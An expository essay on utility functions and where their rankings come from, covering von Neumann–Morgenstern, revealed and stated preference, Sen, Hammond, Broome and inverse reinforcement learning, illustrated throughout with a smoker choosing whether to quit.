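# Utility functions built on what people have reason to value

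## What a utility function represents and where its ranking can come from

A utility function represents a ranking of outcomes by assigning larger numbers to outcomes that rank higher. Economists use utility functions to predict what people will buy and to judge policies, and decision theorists use them to work out which option to take when the results are uncertain. Economists mostly take the ranking from people's preferences, which they infer either from what people choose (revealed preference) or from what people say, usually in a survey (stated preference). Another way to get a ranking is to ask what people have reason to value. This involves considering normative reasons, which count in favour of an option whether or not they move anyone, and judging which outcomes are better. A normative utility function represents a ranking reached in this way. It uses the same mathematics as other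 utility functions, so most of the argument about it concerns what should go into the ranking.

### From a ranking to numbers

A woman who smokes a pack a day could spend the next ten years in one of three ways: she quits, she cuts down to five cigarettes a day, or she carries on. A ranking, from any source, might put quitting first, cutting down second and carrying on last. "Quitting" here covers everything about those years that affects the ranking, including withdrawal. Assigning the numbers 3, 2 and 1 to the outcomes gives a utility function. The numbers 100, 7 and −40 would work equally well because they preserve the same order.

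The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, compares this to listing the alternatives on lined paper, with better ones in higher rows and ties in the same row, and then numbering the rows in any way that gives higher rows higher numbers. Numbers of this sort carry the order and nothing else, which is why economists speak of ordinal utility. With a finite list of outcomes, two conditions on the ranking are enough for such numbers to exist. It must cover every pair, and it must not run in a circle, since no three numbers can each be larger than the next all the way round. (With a continuum of outcomes a further technical condition comes in.)

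A preference is a person's ranking. Hausman argues that in economics it is a total comparative evaluation, meaning that it takes in everything the person considers relevant. Ordinary speakers might say that Bonnie preferred to go out with her friends but stayed at home because she had promised to babysit. An economist would say that, given her promise, she preferred to stay at home. On this account, utility only indicates where something stands in the ranking. Saying that the smoker prefers quitting "because it has more utility" gets the explanation backwards, as if utility were a substance that outcomes contain in different amounts.

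### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A ranking alone is not enough for most decisions, because outcomes are seldom certain. Suppose the smoker can enter a treatment programme that gives her a 50% chance of quitting, a 30% chance of cutting down and a 20% chance of carrying on as before. We can't tell from the numbers 3, 2 and 1 whether the programme is better than cutting down for certain, because they show only the order of the outcomes.

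In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed what more is needed. They treated an uncertain option as a lottery, a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and considered rankings of lotteries that satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires the ranking to place any two lotteries level or one above the other. Transitivity requires that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. Continuity requires that if A ranks above B and B above C, some lottery between A and C ranks level with B. Independence requires that if two lotteries differ in only one prize, which each offers with the same probability, they rank in the same order as those prizes. A background assumption is that only the final probabilities matter, so a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries counts the same as a one-stage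 lottery with the same overall odds.

Given these axioms, there is a utility function *u* on outcomes such that one lottery ranks above another exactly when its expected utility is higher. For a lottery *L* that yields outcomes x₁, x₂, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the expected utility is

U(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The smoker's case shows where the formula comes from. Quitting, the best outcome, gets the number 1, and carrying on, the worst, gets 0. By continuity, some gamble between quitting and carrying on ranks level with cutting down for certain. If that gamble has a 60% chance of quitting, cutting down gets 0.6. By independence, replacing the programme's 30% chance of cutting down with a 30% chance of that gamble doesn't change the programme's place in the ranking. The only possible results are then quitting and carrying on, and the total chance of quitting is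 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.68, which is the same sum as in the formula. The programme therefore ranks above cutting down for certain, which is worth a 0.6 chance of quitting.

The choice of 1 for quitting and 0 for carrying on was arbitrary. If we use 120 and 20 instead, cutting down gets 80 and the programme 88, and the ranking of lotteries stays the same. In general, if *u* represents the ranking in this way, so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*, and no other function does. Hausman compares this freedom to that between the centigrade and Fahrenheit scales. Ratios of differences stay the same: on both scales, the step from cutting down to quitting is two-thirds the size of the step from carrying on to cutting down. But cutting down is "60% as good as quitting" only on the first scale; on the second it would be 67%. Because each function has its own zero and unit, we can't add two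 people's numbers together without some further way of matching the scales.

The numbers now represent more than the order of the outcomes. Squaring them gives 1, 0.36 and 0, which still rank the three outcomes correctly. But a fifty-fifty gamble between quitting and carrying on, which ranked below cutting down (0.5 against 0.6), would rank above it after squaring (0.5 against 0.36).

Transitivity is the most compelling of the axioms. Someone who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x should be willing to pay a small fee for each of three exchanges that bring her back to where she began. Hausman also cites the philosopher John Broome's argument that transitivity is part of the logic of comparatives such as "better than", which applies even more directly to betterness than to preference. Completeness is harder to defend. It does not seem irrational to be unable to rank two options, and no single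 utility function fully captures a ranking with gaps, called a partial ordering. Hausman suggests reading the axiom as a limit on where the theory applies. Continuity implies that if Arlo prefers $100 to $10 and $10 to slow, fatal torture, then some gamble between the $100 and the torture, with a real chance of the torture, is worth at least $10 to him. It is not obvious that he would be irrational to refuse every such gamble. Independence has been the most controversial axiom, although it has a simple defence. If two lotteries depend on the same coin flip and pay the same on tails, but one pays better on heads, you can do no worse by taking that one and may do better.

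None of the axioms concerns what is worth wanting. A ranking that put carrying on first and quitting last would also satisfy all four, so by the theorem it would have a utility function too. In Hausman's example, Peter prefers a side serving of mouse droppings to carrots, which is consistent with the theory unless he also prefers being healthy to being unhealthy. Hausman thinks some preferences are irrational even if they are consistent, and cites Derek Parfit's case of a person who is indifferent to what happens on future Tuesdays.

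The theorem also does not require the ranking to be a preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes that the logical properties of "better than" seem to be the same whether or not it expresses somebody's wishes. Broome has built much of his work on this idea. He applied formal methods from economics to the structure of good in *Weighing goods* (1991), and advised moral philosophers to borrow the form of economists' theories but not their substance in *Ethics out of Economics* (1999).

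### What became of the word "utility"

Utility once measured happiness or usefulness, as a newcomer to economics might still expect. Broome (1999), in *‘Utility’*, traces the word from its ordinary sense of usefulness to Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, who narrowed it to an object's tendency to produce benefit, pleasure or happiness. W. S. Jevons brought Bentham's definition into economics in the 1870s. After Jevons, the meaning shifted from an object's tendency to produce good to the good it produces, so a person's "utility" came to mean her own good.

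At that stage, preference was thought to follow from utility, so a person preferred whatever gave her more pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto reversed the order in the early twentieth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so social scientists should confine themselves to comparisons of more and less. In the 1930s John Hicks and Roy Allen wanted to remove measurable utility from economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference by choice and drop the mental state as well, but most economists have not followed him. The theorem brought back measurable utility, but as a set of numbers constructed to fit a ranking. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, von Neumann and Morgenstern called their standpoint on the question "mainly opportunistic". For the book, they assumed that everyone aims at money, and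 that money is identical with whatever satisfaction or utility each person desires.

Utility has kept its ethical meaning. Welfare economists, who judge how good or bad states of affairs are, still write the value of a society as a function of its members' utilities, W(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ), where each *u* stands for how well off a person is. Utilitarians take this value to be the sum of everyone's wellbeing, though few of them now equate wellbeing with pleasure, a view that Broome calls old-fashioned in *Modern utilitarianism*.

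The word "utility" therefore has two meanings, and Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, blames this ambiguity for a mistake. Many economists assume that the utility in the expected-utility formula measures a person's good, up to the choice of zero and unit. That would imply that risk to her good doesn't matter. For example, if the goodness of a day were the number of hours she spent thinking about philosophy, an hour for certain would be exactly as good as a coin toss between two hours and none. Quite plausibly the certain hour is better, and the theorem permits that, because utility can rise more and more slowly as good increases, so that gambles with her good count as bad for her. The smoker's 0.6 could therefore reflect how good cutting down is, the degree of risk aversion in the ranking, or both.

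Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1951 that one could square the utility numbers and describe the same behaviour as maximizing the expected value of their square roots, so the theorem gives no special ethical standing to the scale it uses. Measuring welfare on that scale would let people's tastes for gambling govern the distribution of income. John Harsanyi, an economist and a utilitarian, argued in 1975 that the numbers do have a legitimate place in ethics, because they express how important people's needs and interests are to them. Broome thinks the word "utility" misled Harsanyi, though he allows that Harsanyi's own work supplies a much better argument against Arrow. Arrow was right about what the theorem establishes by itself, since a utility function can represent betterness among lotteries without settling whether its numbers are amounts of good.

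### Choices, answers and reasons

The smoker buys a pack every morning. She tells her friends and her doctor that she wants to stop, and she has health reasons to do so.

An economist who works from choices infers the smoker's ranking from her purchases. Samuelson's idea was that this can be done if a person's choices are consistent, meaning that if she ever picks x when y is available, she never picks y alone from any set that contains both. The smoker meets this condition because she always carries on as before, although she could buy nothing or make a pack last four days. Carrying on therefore ranks first. Her choices don't show how she ranks the other two options, because she has never had to choose between just those.

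Even the smoker's top-ranked option can be inferred from her choices only with an assumption about what she believes. Hausman's example is Romeo, who takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead. He could in fact have eloped with her, but it would be absurd to conclude that he preferred death to eloping. Similarly, if the smoker is convinced that every attempt to quit will fail, her purchases show that she ranks smoking above trying to quit and failing. She may still rank successfully quitting above both.

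Someone who works from survey answers would ask her to rank the options, and she puts quitting first, cutting down second and carrying on last. The interviewer might also ask her to compare cutting down for certain with a gamble between quitting and carrying on. The chance of quitting that would make the two equally attractive to her sets the utility of cutting down relative to the other options. This ranking contradicts the one from the shop. A utility function can represent either ranking, and mathematics can't show which function to use.

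Someone who ranks outcomes by reasons treats the smoker's purchases and survey answers as evidence at most. They consider what counts for and against each outcome: the risk of disease, the money, the pleasure of smoking, the misery of withdrawal, and perhaps the fact that she wants to stop. They then weigh these and defend the result. The ranking may match her survey answers without being based on them. If she tells the interviewer next month that she is happy as she is, the ranking based on her answers reverses, but the ranking based on reasons changes only to the extent that her change of heart is itself a reason. Continuing to smoke might rank above quitting for a woman of ninety with few other pleasures. In *Why economics needs ethical theory*, Broome (2009) asks economists to work this way, making their ethical judgements explicit and being ready to argue for them.

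In *Ethics out of Economics*, Broome uses his own toothbrushing to argue that a person can prefer what is worse for him. He brushes thoroughly twice a day, so if preference means what one would choose, he prefers thorough brushing to a quick swish. His dentist has been hinting that the brushing wears his teeth out. If the dentist is right, Broome prefers the option that is worse for him. The example counts against a view many welfare economists would take, that there is no separate question about what is better for a person because it just is what she prefers.

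Broome suspects that the theory draws its appeal from a liberal conviction that people should run their own lives, but he thinks this conviction supports a claim about what should be done, not about what is better. In one example, a flood will soon ruin the farmers on one bank of a valley and enrich those on the other, who will lose their competitors. Flood works would leave everyone modestly prosperous, but every farmer optimistically expects the flood to hit the other bank, so they all oppose the works. Broome holds that building the works would be better, but he is inclined to think they should not go ahead when everyone opposes them. Similarly, a government could leave the smoker free to buy cigarettes and still rank quitting above continuing to smoke.

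## What choices and survey answers leave out

The smoker keeps buying cigarettes but says in surveys that she would rather quit, so her choices and her answers give opposite rankings. Critics of both kinds of evidence argue either that they are poor guides to what a person prefers or that preference is the wrong thing to look for. Defenders reply that choices and answers can still serve the limited purposes for which economists use them.

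### From purchases to a utility function

Suppose a shopper has $10 in a week when apples cost $1 and loaves cost $2, and she buys six apples and two loaves. She could have bought two apples and four loaves for the same money, so an economist infers that she prefers the first basket to the second. The next week she has $8, apples cost $2 and loaves cost $1, and she buys two apples and four loaves. This doesn't contradict the earlier choice, because the first basket would now have cost $14. The two choices would have conflicted if she'd had $14 to spend and still bought the second basket.

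With a longer record, the economist also checks for loops, in which basket A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite record of purchases contains no such loop, some utility function fits it, meaning that each basket the shopper bought has the highest utility of all those she could afford at the time. For the two baskets here, utilities of 2 and 1 fit the record.

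This method assumes that the shopper's tastes stayed the same from one week to the next. It also depends on her beliefs, as in Romeo's case, because in the standard model described in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, people choose the action they rank highest among those they believe are feasible.

The same choice under uncertainty can point to differently shaped utility functions, depending on what the person believes about the odds. Suppose a homeowner refuses to pay $100 for insurance against a flood that would cost her $10,000. If she thinks the chance of a flood is 0.5%, the insurance would pay her $50 on average, and her refusal fits someone who wants the most money on average. If she thinks the chance is 5%, it would pay $500 on average, and her refusal suggests that she likes taking risks.

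The philosopher Johanna Thoma accepts this point in *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021) but thinks it weakens the theory only to a limited extent. She argues that economists need to consult a person's beliefs to describe the options she is choosing between, but can still treat preference itself as a pattern in her behaviour. For example, Romeo believed Juliet was dead, so economists would describe him as choosing poison over a life without her.

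### Sen on welfare and commitment

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, criticised revealed preference theory for presuming both too little and too much. As he later summarised the argument, it presumes too little because choice is not the only source of information about preference and welfare, and too much because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which the person's own welfare may be only one.

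Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, explained how the theory can make everyone look selfish by definition. If you choose x over y, the economist says that you prefer x, defines your utility as numbers representing your preferences, and takes you to be furthering your own interests whenever you choose what has the most utility. As long as you are consistent, you will seem to maximize your own utility whether you are an egoist, an altruist or a class-conscious militant. Sen agreed with Samuelson that the theory isn't meaningless, since people's choices could turn out to be inconsistent, but he thought this was hard to test. People like variety, so examining choices one at a time may be misleading, and when choices are spread over time, an inconsistency is hard to distinguish from a change of taste.

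Sen's main example of a motive that the theory obscures is commitment, which he distinguished from sympathy. If hearing about the torture of strangers makes you feel sick, your concern for them is sympathy, and helping them may make you feel better. If hearing about it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to act to stop it, your concern is commitment. Someone acting from commitment may knowingly choose an option that leaves her worse off than another she could have chosen. Her choice is then poor evidence about her welfare, even though she made no mistake. In *Why exactly is commitment important for rationality*, Sen argued that a person can have good reason to pursue aims other than her own interest, and even to follow rules that go beyond pursuing her own goals.

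Hausman's definition of preference deals with part of this objection, because Bonnie's ranking reflects her promise to babysit. But a ranking that reflects her promises is no longer a ranking of how well her own life goes. Sen makes the same complaint in a passage of his essay quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), where he says that economists expect a single ordering to show what is in a person's interest, how well off he is, what he thinks ought to be done and what he actually chooses. Hausman's definition is best suited to showing what a person actually chooses.

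Sen (1993) later argued, in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, that observers can recognise consistency only by referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. In his best-known example, a dinner guest declines the last apple in the bowl out of politeness, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. He chooses nothing over an apple in the first case and an apple over nothing in the second. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference theory defines consistency by choices alone, regardless of motives, so by that test the guest is inconsistent.

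A defender can reply that "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different outcomes. The guest's choices then fit a single ranking. But the defender needs to know about table manners to decide that the difference matters. Without some limit on redescribing outcomes, any apparent inconsistency could be removed this way.

### The same behaviour with opposite goals

AI researchers face a similar problem when they use people's actions to infer what they want, so that machines can help them get it. This is called inverse reinforcement learning, and the researchers look for a "reward function", which scores actions in particular situations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer about a person's preferences without first assuming how rational that person is.

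A person can be modelled as a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of her rationality and biases. Her policy, π, is her behaviour in every possible situation, so a pair of *R* and *p* fits the evidence if *p*(*R*) = π. For any reward function and any policy, some planner turns one into the other, since a planner could produce that policy whatever the reward. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any goal.

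The smoker's daily purchase could come from someone who likes carrying on best and picks what she likes best. It could also come from someone who likes carrying on least and always picks what she likes least, or from someone who cares about nothing and buys a pack by fixed routine. Most people would prefer a fourth explanation, that she wants to quit but gives in to craving. That explanation also has an opposite. For any planner *p*, we can define a reversed planner −*p* that treats each reward function as *p* would treat its negative. Then

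(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π,

so reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the behaviour exactly as it was.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward function. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only a few extra instructions, so a sensible explanation and its opposite are about equally simple. The three crude explanations are also close to the simplest possible, because any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and each crude one adds little to a description of that behaviour.

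These results depend on the programming language, because in a contrived language the sensible explanation could be a single character. The proof assumes a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. The further claim that the sensible explanation is more complex than the crude ones is a conjecture. To support it, Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of those people's preferences would have to include how strong the effect was and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to separate goals from biases. This evidence is suggestive at best, but the problem of opposite goals would remain even if the sensible explanation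 were the simplest of all, because its opposite would be nearly as simple.

More observation wouldn't help either, since the argument assumes that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Most people would reject the explanation that the smoker always tries to do what she likes least, but they would reject it because of what they already assume about people, and an observer can't learn those assumptions from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions, and compare their result to David Hume's argument that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone. They think humans must share many such assumptions, because people often agree about when someone is being irrational.

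### What later work has added

Later researchers have mostly accepted this result and asked how much an observer can learn with extra assumptions or extra data. Even a correct assumption about the planner leaves some ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem for an agent that plans in a known way, discounts the future at a known rate β, and lives in an environment with known probabilities. Its behaviour still doesn't distinguish a reward function *r* from

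*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + Φ(*s*) − β E[Φ(*s*′)],

where *s* is the present situation, *a* the action, *s*′ the next situation, E the expected value and Φ any bounded function of situations. The added terms cancel over time. What the agent loses in expectation on the way into a situation it regains, after discounting, once it gets there. Only the value of Φ at the starting point is left, and no action can change that. The ambiguity is harmless while the probabilities stay the same. If a new policy changes them, the terms may no longer cancel, and the two reward functions can recommend different actions.

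Knowing exactly how impatient someone is may not be enough to correct for it. Suppose we know how much extra weight the smoker gives to the next few minutes, and we want to infer her goals from her behaviour and work out what she would do if she discounted the future steadily. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that, unless the two ways of discounting agree over every time horizon that matters, there are environments in which her behaviour leaves her goals too uncertain for us to do this.

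Wrong assumptions about how people act cause larger errors. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work, including a 2022 proof by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate that an incorrect model of how people act almost always leads to an incorrect reward function. In some settings with continuous actions, arbitrarily small errors in the model can produce almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred rewards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that including prior knowledge about the true rewards leaves the analysis largely unchanged.

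Schwarzer and colleagues propose learning the connection between goals and behaviour from examples. They train a model on behaviour whose rewards are already known, so that it can predict the rewards behind new behaviour. They prove that with enough data this method does as well as any method could, provided that the new behaviour comes from the same source as the examples. In their experiments it came close to the maximum score on an earlier test using suboptimal behaviour and did well on simulated robot tasks. This is progress for robots, because researchers set the tasks and so know the goals. For the smoker, someone would first have to collect examples of people whose true goals are known, and deciding which goals are truly theirs would bring back the normative assumptions.

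### What people say they would pay

People's purchases reveal little about how much they value some things, such as the survival of a remote seabird colony they will never visit. Economists estimate such values with contingent valuation surveys. They describe a change, such as a programme to protect the colony, and how people would pay for it, perhaps through a one-off tax. They then ask each respondent for the most she would pay, or whether she would vote for the programme at a given price. In the voting version, researchers vary the price between respondents and estimate average willingness to pay from how quickly support falls as the price rises. They multiply that average by the number of households to get a total value.

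To interpret the answers as preferences, economists have to assume that people rank the same options the same way however they are asked. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic tested this in 1971 with pairs of bets. In one pair, the first bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The second gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both paid about $3.95 on average. Many people chose the safer bet when asked which they would rather play, but put a higher price on the riskier one when asked what each was worth to them. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds.

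This pattern, known as preference reversal, is difficult to fit into any utility function. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet but values it at $4 and the riskier one at $6. Her preferences then form a circle, because she prefers the safer bet to the riskier one, ranks the riskier one level with $6, prefers $6 to $4, and ranks $4 level with the safer bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to show that the effect had no bearing on economics. They tested many possible explanations, including that people hadn't taken the questions seriously because no real money was at stake. When they paid people according to their answers, the reversals persisted. People who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one about 56% of the time without incentives, and about 70% of the time with them. Reversals in the other direction were much rarer, so random errors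 can't explain the pattern.

In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues surveyed people about a public good, asking what their households would pay to stop migratory waterfowl from drowning in uncovered ponds of waste oil. Separate groups considered 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so a hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the average by only 10%.

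Economists call it insensitivity to scope when the amount people say they would pay barely changes with the size of the benefit. If people care about the number of birds, protecting 200,000 should be worth noticeably more to them than protecting 2,000, even if each additional bird matters less than the one before. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues suggested that respondents pictured a single exhausted bird soaked in oil and put a dollar figure on how it made them feel. On that reading, the answers express an attitude and are weak evidence of how people would trade money against birds.

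The bird survey doesn't discredit every survey of this type. Its respondents also learned that the deaths amounted to much less than 1%, less than 1% or about 2% of the bird population, all of which may have sounded small. Exxon funded the work after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when large survey estimates could have increased what the company owed. In other surveys that asked separate groups about different quantities, people have often offered more money for larger quantities, though critics dispute whether the increase was large enough.

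In 1993 a panel of experts convened by the US government and chaired by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow concluded that careful surveys could be reliable enough to serve as a starting point in court cases about environmental damage. The panel favoured asking people to vote on a programme at a stated price, reminding them of their budgets, and checking that answers change with the size of the benefit. In *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (2017), still a standard reference, Robert Johnston and colleagues advise researchers to test the questionnaire on ordinary people first, describe exactly what will change, and make respondents believe that their answers could affect what happens. These precautions can exclude many careless or confused answers, but they can't guarantee that a person had a settled preference before the interviewer asked.

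### Noise, mistakes and the wrong target

Some of this criticism concerns errors in the data, such as when a shopper picks up the wrong loaf or a survey respondent guesses. If these errors are random, more data will reduce their effect. But more data won't solve preference reversals, which run mostly in one direction, or the opposite-goals problem, which arises even when an observer has perfect data.

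A different complaint is that people's preferences are mistaken. Romeo wouldn't have wanted the poison if he had known Juliet was alive, and the smoker may buy a pack because she wrongly believes she could never quit. Someone who makes this complaint can still base the utility function on preferences, using what people would prefer if they were better informed. Armstrong and Mindermann's result, that an observer needs assumptions about rationality to identify a person's goals, is also compatible with holding that those goals are what matters.

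Preference may also be the wrong thing to measure. Suppose a woman gives a kidney to a stranger because she believes she ought to. She understands the risks and says she prefers to donate. Her choice and her answer agree, and both may be free of error, but they don't show that donating is better for her, as Sen's account of commitment explains. Similarly, if someone has learned to expect very little, her saying she is content doesn't show that she has enough. Better data or better-informed people would not resolve this last objection, so it is the only one that gives a reason to reject preference as the basis of the ranking.

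In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer reply that standard economics doesn't try to discover what is good for people in this sense. Economists use choice data to predict what people will do when prices, incomes or institutions change, and they use "welfare" to mean what people would choose. Gul and Pesendorfer consider improving people's goals a therapist's job. This is a reasonable defence of revealed preference as a tool for prediction. But a government that wants to know whether a tobacco tax makes smokers better off can't find out from a measure that defines welfare as what smokers would choose.

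## Utility as the function that ought to be maximized

In *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (1992), the economist Peter Hammond defined a person's utility as the function whose expected value we ought to maximize when a decision affects only that person. Utility in this sense doesn't depend on what people choose. Hammond often called it "welfare" to distinguish it from older notions of utility, such as pleasure.

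Suppose the smoker's doctor must choose a treatment for her, and the choice affects nobody else. The doctor knows that she enjoys cigarettes, that withdrawal would make her miserable for a month, and that she says she wants to quit. If her utility represented her stated preferences, her wish to quit would determine the choice. Under Hammond's definition, the doctor has to ask whether each of these facts ought to affect the choice, and by how much. A doctor who thinks only happiness matters may arrive at a different utility function from one who gives weight to the smoker's own wishes. Hammond welcomed this result because he thought that whether tastes, desires and happiness are relevant is an ethical question.

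The definition assumes that such a function exists. The right decisions might not follow any pattern that a set of numbers could represent. Hammond's main argument is meant to rule this out.

### From decision trees to a utility function

Von Neumann and Morgenstern began with a ranking of lotteries. Hammond knew that many ethical theorists would object to starting there, some because they thought ethics too subtle to reduce to a ranking. He replied that a ranking can be immensely complicated. In chess, each player has an optimal strategy, as Ernst Zermelo showed in 1913, but the game is too complex for anyone to find it. Hammond also tried to avoid the objection by starting with claims about how to act and proving from them that a ranking exists.

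His construction begins with a domain of consequences, each describing everything ethically relevant about how things turn out. A decision tree sets out a problem in stages. At some points the decision maker chooses a branch, at others the branch is random with known probabilities, and each path ends in a consequence. A behaviour norm specifies which choices are acceptable at every decision point in every tree. It can allow several choices at a point but must allow at least one.

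Hammond's first axiom, unrestricted domain, requires the norm to cover every logically possible finite tree, because a complete ethical theory should be able to handle any problem, even a hypothetical one. The second, consistency, requires the norm to recommend the same choices at any point in a tree as it would if the tree had started there. The third, consequentialism, requires the norm to lead to the same results in any two trees that make the same consequences available with the same probabilities, regardless of the order in which the choices come.

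These three axioms rule out a ranking that runs in a circle. Suppose the norm recommended quitting over cutting down, cutting down over carrying on, and carrying on over quitting. If the smoker could choose any of the three, the norm would have to allow at least one, say quitting. Now suppose she chooses in two steps, first either cutting down or moving on to a choice between quitting and carrying on. The same three outcomes are available, so by consequentialism the norm must still allow her to end up quitting. But by consistency it must recommend carrying on over quitting at the second step, which is a contradiction. A similar tree rules out each of the other two options. Because the norm must also allow at least one option in any pair, it ranks every pair, with a tie if it allows both.

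A different pair of trees gives the independence axiom. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a blood test will show that the smoker can take either of two drugs, A and B. In the first tree, the doctor chooses between the drugs after the test if the smoker can take them, and otherwise the smoker gets counselling. In the second tree, the doctor must decide before the test between "A if possible, otherwise counselling" and "B if possible, otherwise counselling". The overall odds are the same in both trees, so the norm must lead to the same results. By consistency, its recommendation after the test must match its recommendation in a simple choice between A and B. If A is the right choice there, the plan that includes A is right too, whatever happens to people who can't take either drug.

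The three axioms don't guarantee a utility function. Hammond's counterexample is a norm that ranks lotteries by the chance of the best outcome and uses the chance of the second-best only to break ties. Under this norm, any increase in the smoker's chance of quitting, however small, would outweigh any increase in her chance of cutting down instead of carrying on. No utilities assigned to the three outcomes give expected values that match this ranking. Hammond therefore added a fourth axiom, continuity, which requires that a choice that remains acceptable as the probabilities in a tree approach certain values also be acceptable at those values. Any norm that satisfies all four axioms always maximizes the expected value of some utility function on consequences. As in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, only the function's zero and unit are arbitrary.

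### Who rejects the axioms

Hammond names Isaac Levi, Teddy Seidenfeld and Truman Bewley as critics who don't accept that a ranking must be complete. They could object to treating two options as tied whenever the norm allows both, since the options might instead be impossible to rank against each other.

A sensible person can violate consistency, even though it seems almost trivial that someone at a decision point should consider only the choices that remain. In 1989 the economist Mark Machina described a mother who has one treat and two children. She thinks it equally good for either child to get it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to one of them. Her daughter wins the toss, and her son asks for another toss. If the mother considered only her remaining options, she would toss again, and would have to keep tossing. She sensibly gives her daughter the treat, because her son has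 already had his chance. The philosopher Edward McClennen similarly argued that it can be rational to carry out a plan because one has made it, even if one would choose differently starting afresh.

Hammond answers such cases by describing the consequences more fully, as defenders of revealed preference can do with the last apple. If getting the treat "after a fair toss" counts as a separate consequence, the mother is consistent. He also counts a resolution to stick to a plan as part of the consequences if it is ethically relevant. But with an unrestricted domain, any consequence can appear at the end of any branch, so the norm would have to cover trees in which the daughter gets the treat "after a fair toss" although nobody has tossed a coin. It isn't clear that such trees are possible.

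The same reply is central to the dispute about consequentialism, a word Elizabeth Anscombe used in 1958 for a doctrine she was attacking. Sen argued that even an account of consequences broad enough to include the value of actions and the violation of rights could leave a gap between judging an act by its consequences and judging it right or wrong. Hammond would close any such gap by counting whatever was missing as a consequence. He accepts Bernard Williams's point that this makes consequentialism a tautology, and says that it has meaning only once someone specifies which consequences count.

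Continuity, which Hammond calls a minor axiom, excludes leximin, a view that some philosophers take seriously. Leximin ranks distributions of wellbeing by how well off the worst-off person is, then by how well off the second worst-off is if there is a tie, and so on. Parfit thought it expressed John Rawls's true view about equality. Broome points out that no function can represent this ranking, because no gain to better-off people, however large, can make up for the smallest loss to the worst-off. Anyone who holds this view will regard continuity as an ethical claim and reject it.

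### Betterness instead of "ought"

Broome's utility function represents betterness, meaning which outcomes and gambles are better for a person, and doesn't determine how we ought to choose between them. In *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, Broome (1993) adds that using the economists' axioms in this way doesn't suggest any connection between what is good for a person and what she prefers.

The remaining step is to show that betterness satisfies the axioms. *The Coherence of Good* (1991), a chapter of Broome's *Weighing Goods*, argues that it does, both for what is better for each person and for what is better overall. Elsewhere Broome says, a little more cautiously, that betterness satisfies them fairly well though not perfectly, and probably better than people's actual preferences do.

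Hammond's function and Broome's can rank the same outcomes differently. Suppose the smoker would be better off if her doctor treated her against her will, but the doctor ought not to do it. Hammond's function must rank forced treatment below leaving her alone, perhaps because being overruled is one of the consequences. Broome's function can rank forced treatment higher, because the objection to it belongs to a separate account of what doctors may do. Broome likewise distinguished what is better from what ought to be done when he judged that the flood works would be better even if the government shouldn't build them.

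Broome also insists on comparisons. If we know only that water, beer and Coke would all be good for a thirsty person, we can't tell which would be best to give her. He thinks Epicurus went wrong by overlooking this. Epicurus argued that death does us no harm because only sensations are good or bad for us, and the dead have none. But even if only sensations matter, a death that cuts short a pleasant life is worse than living on, because living on would have brought more good sensations. Broome argues that to call a life good is always to compare it with some alternative, such as dying now. So if we knew which things are better than which, we would know all there is to know about goodness.

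### Fifty years or a gamble

Suppose that 50 more years of life would be exactly as good for a woman as an even chance of 30 or 80 more years. We can choose any zero and unit for her utility function, so let u(30) = 0 and u(80) = 1. Then

u(50) = ½u(30) + ½u(80) = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5.

These numbers can help rank other prospects. An operation with a 20% chance of giving her 30 years, a 50% chance of 50 and a 30% chance of 80 has an expected utility of 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.55. It is therefore better for her than 50 years for certain, which has a utility of 0.5.

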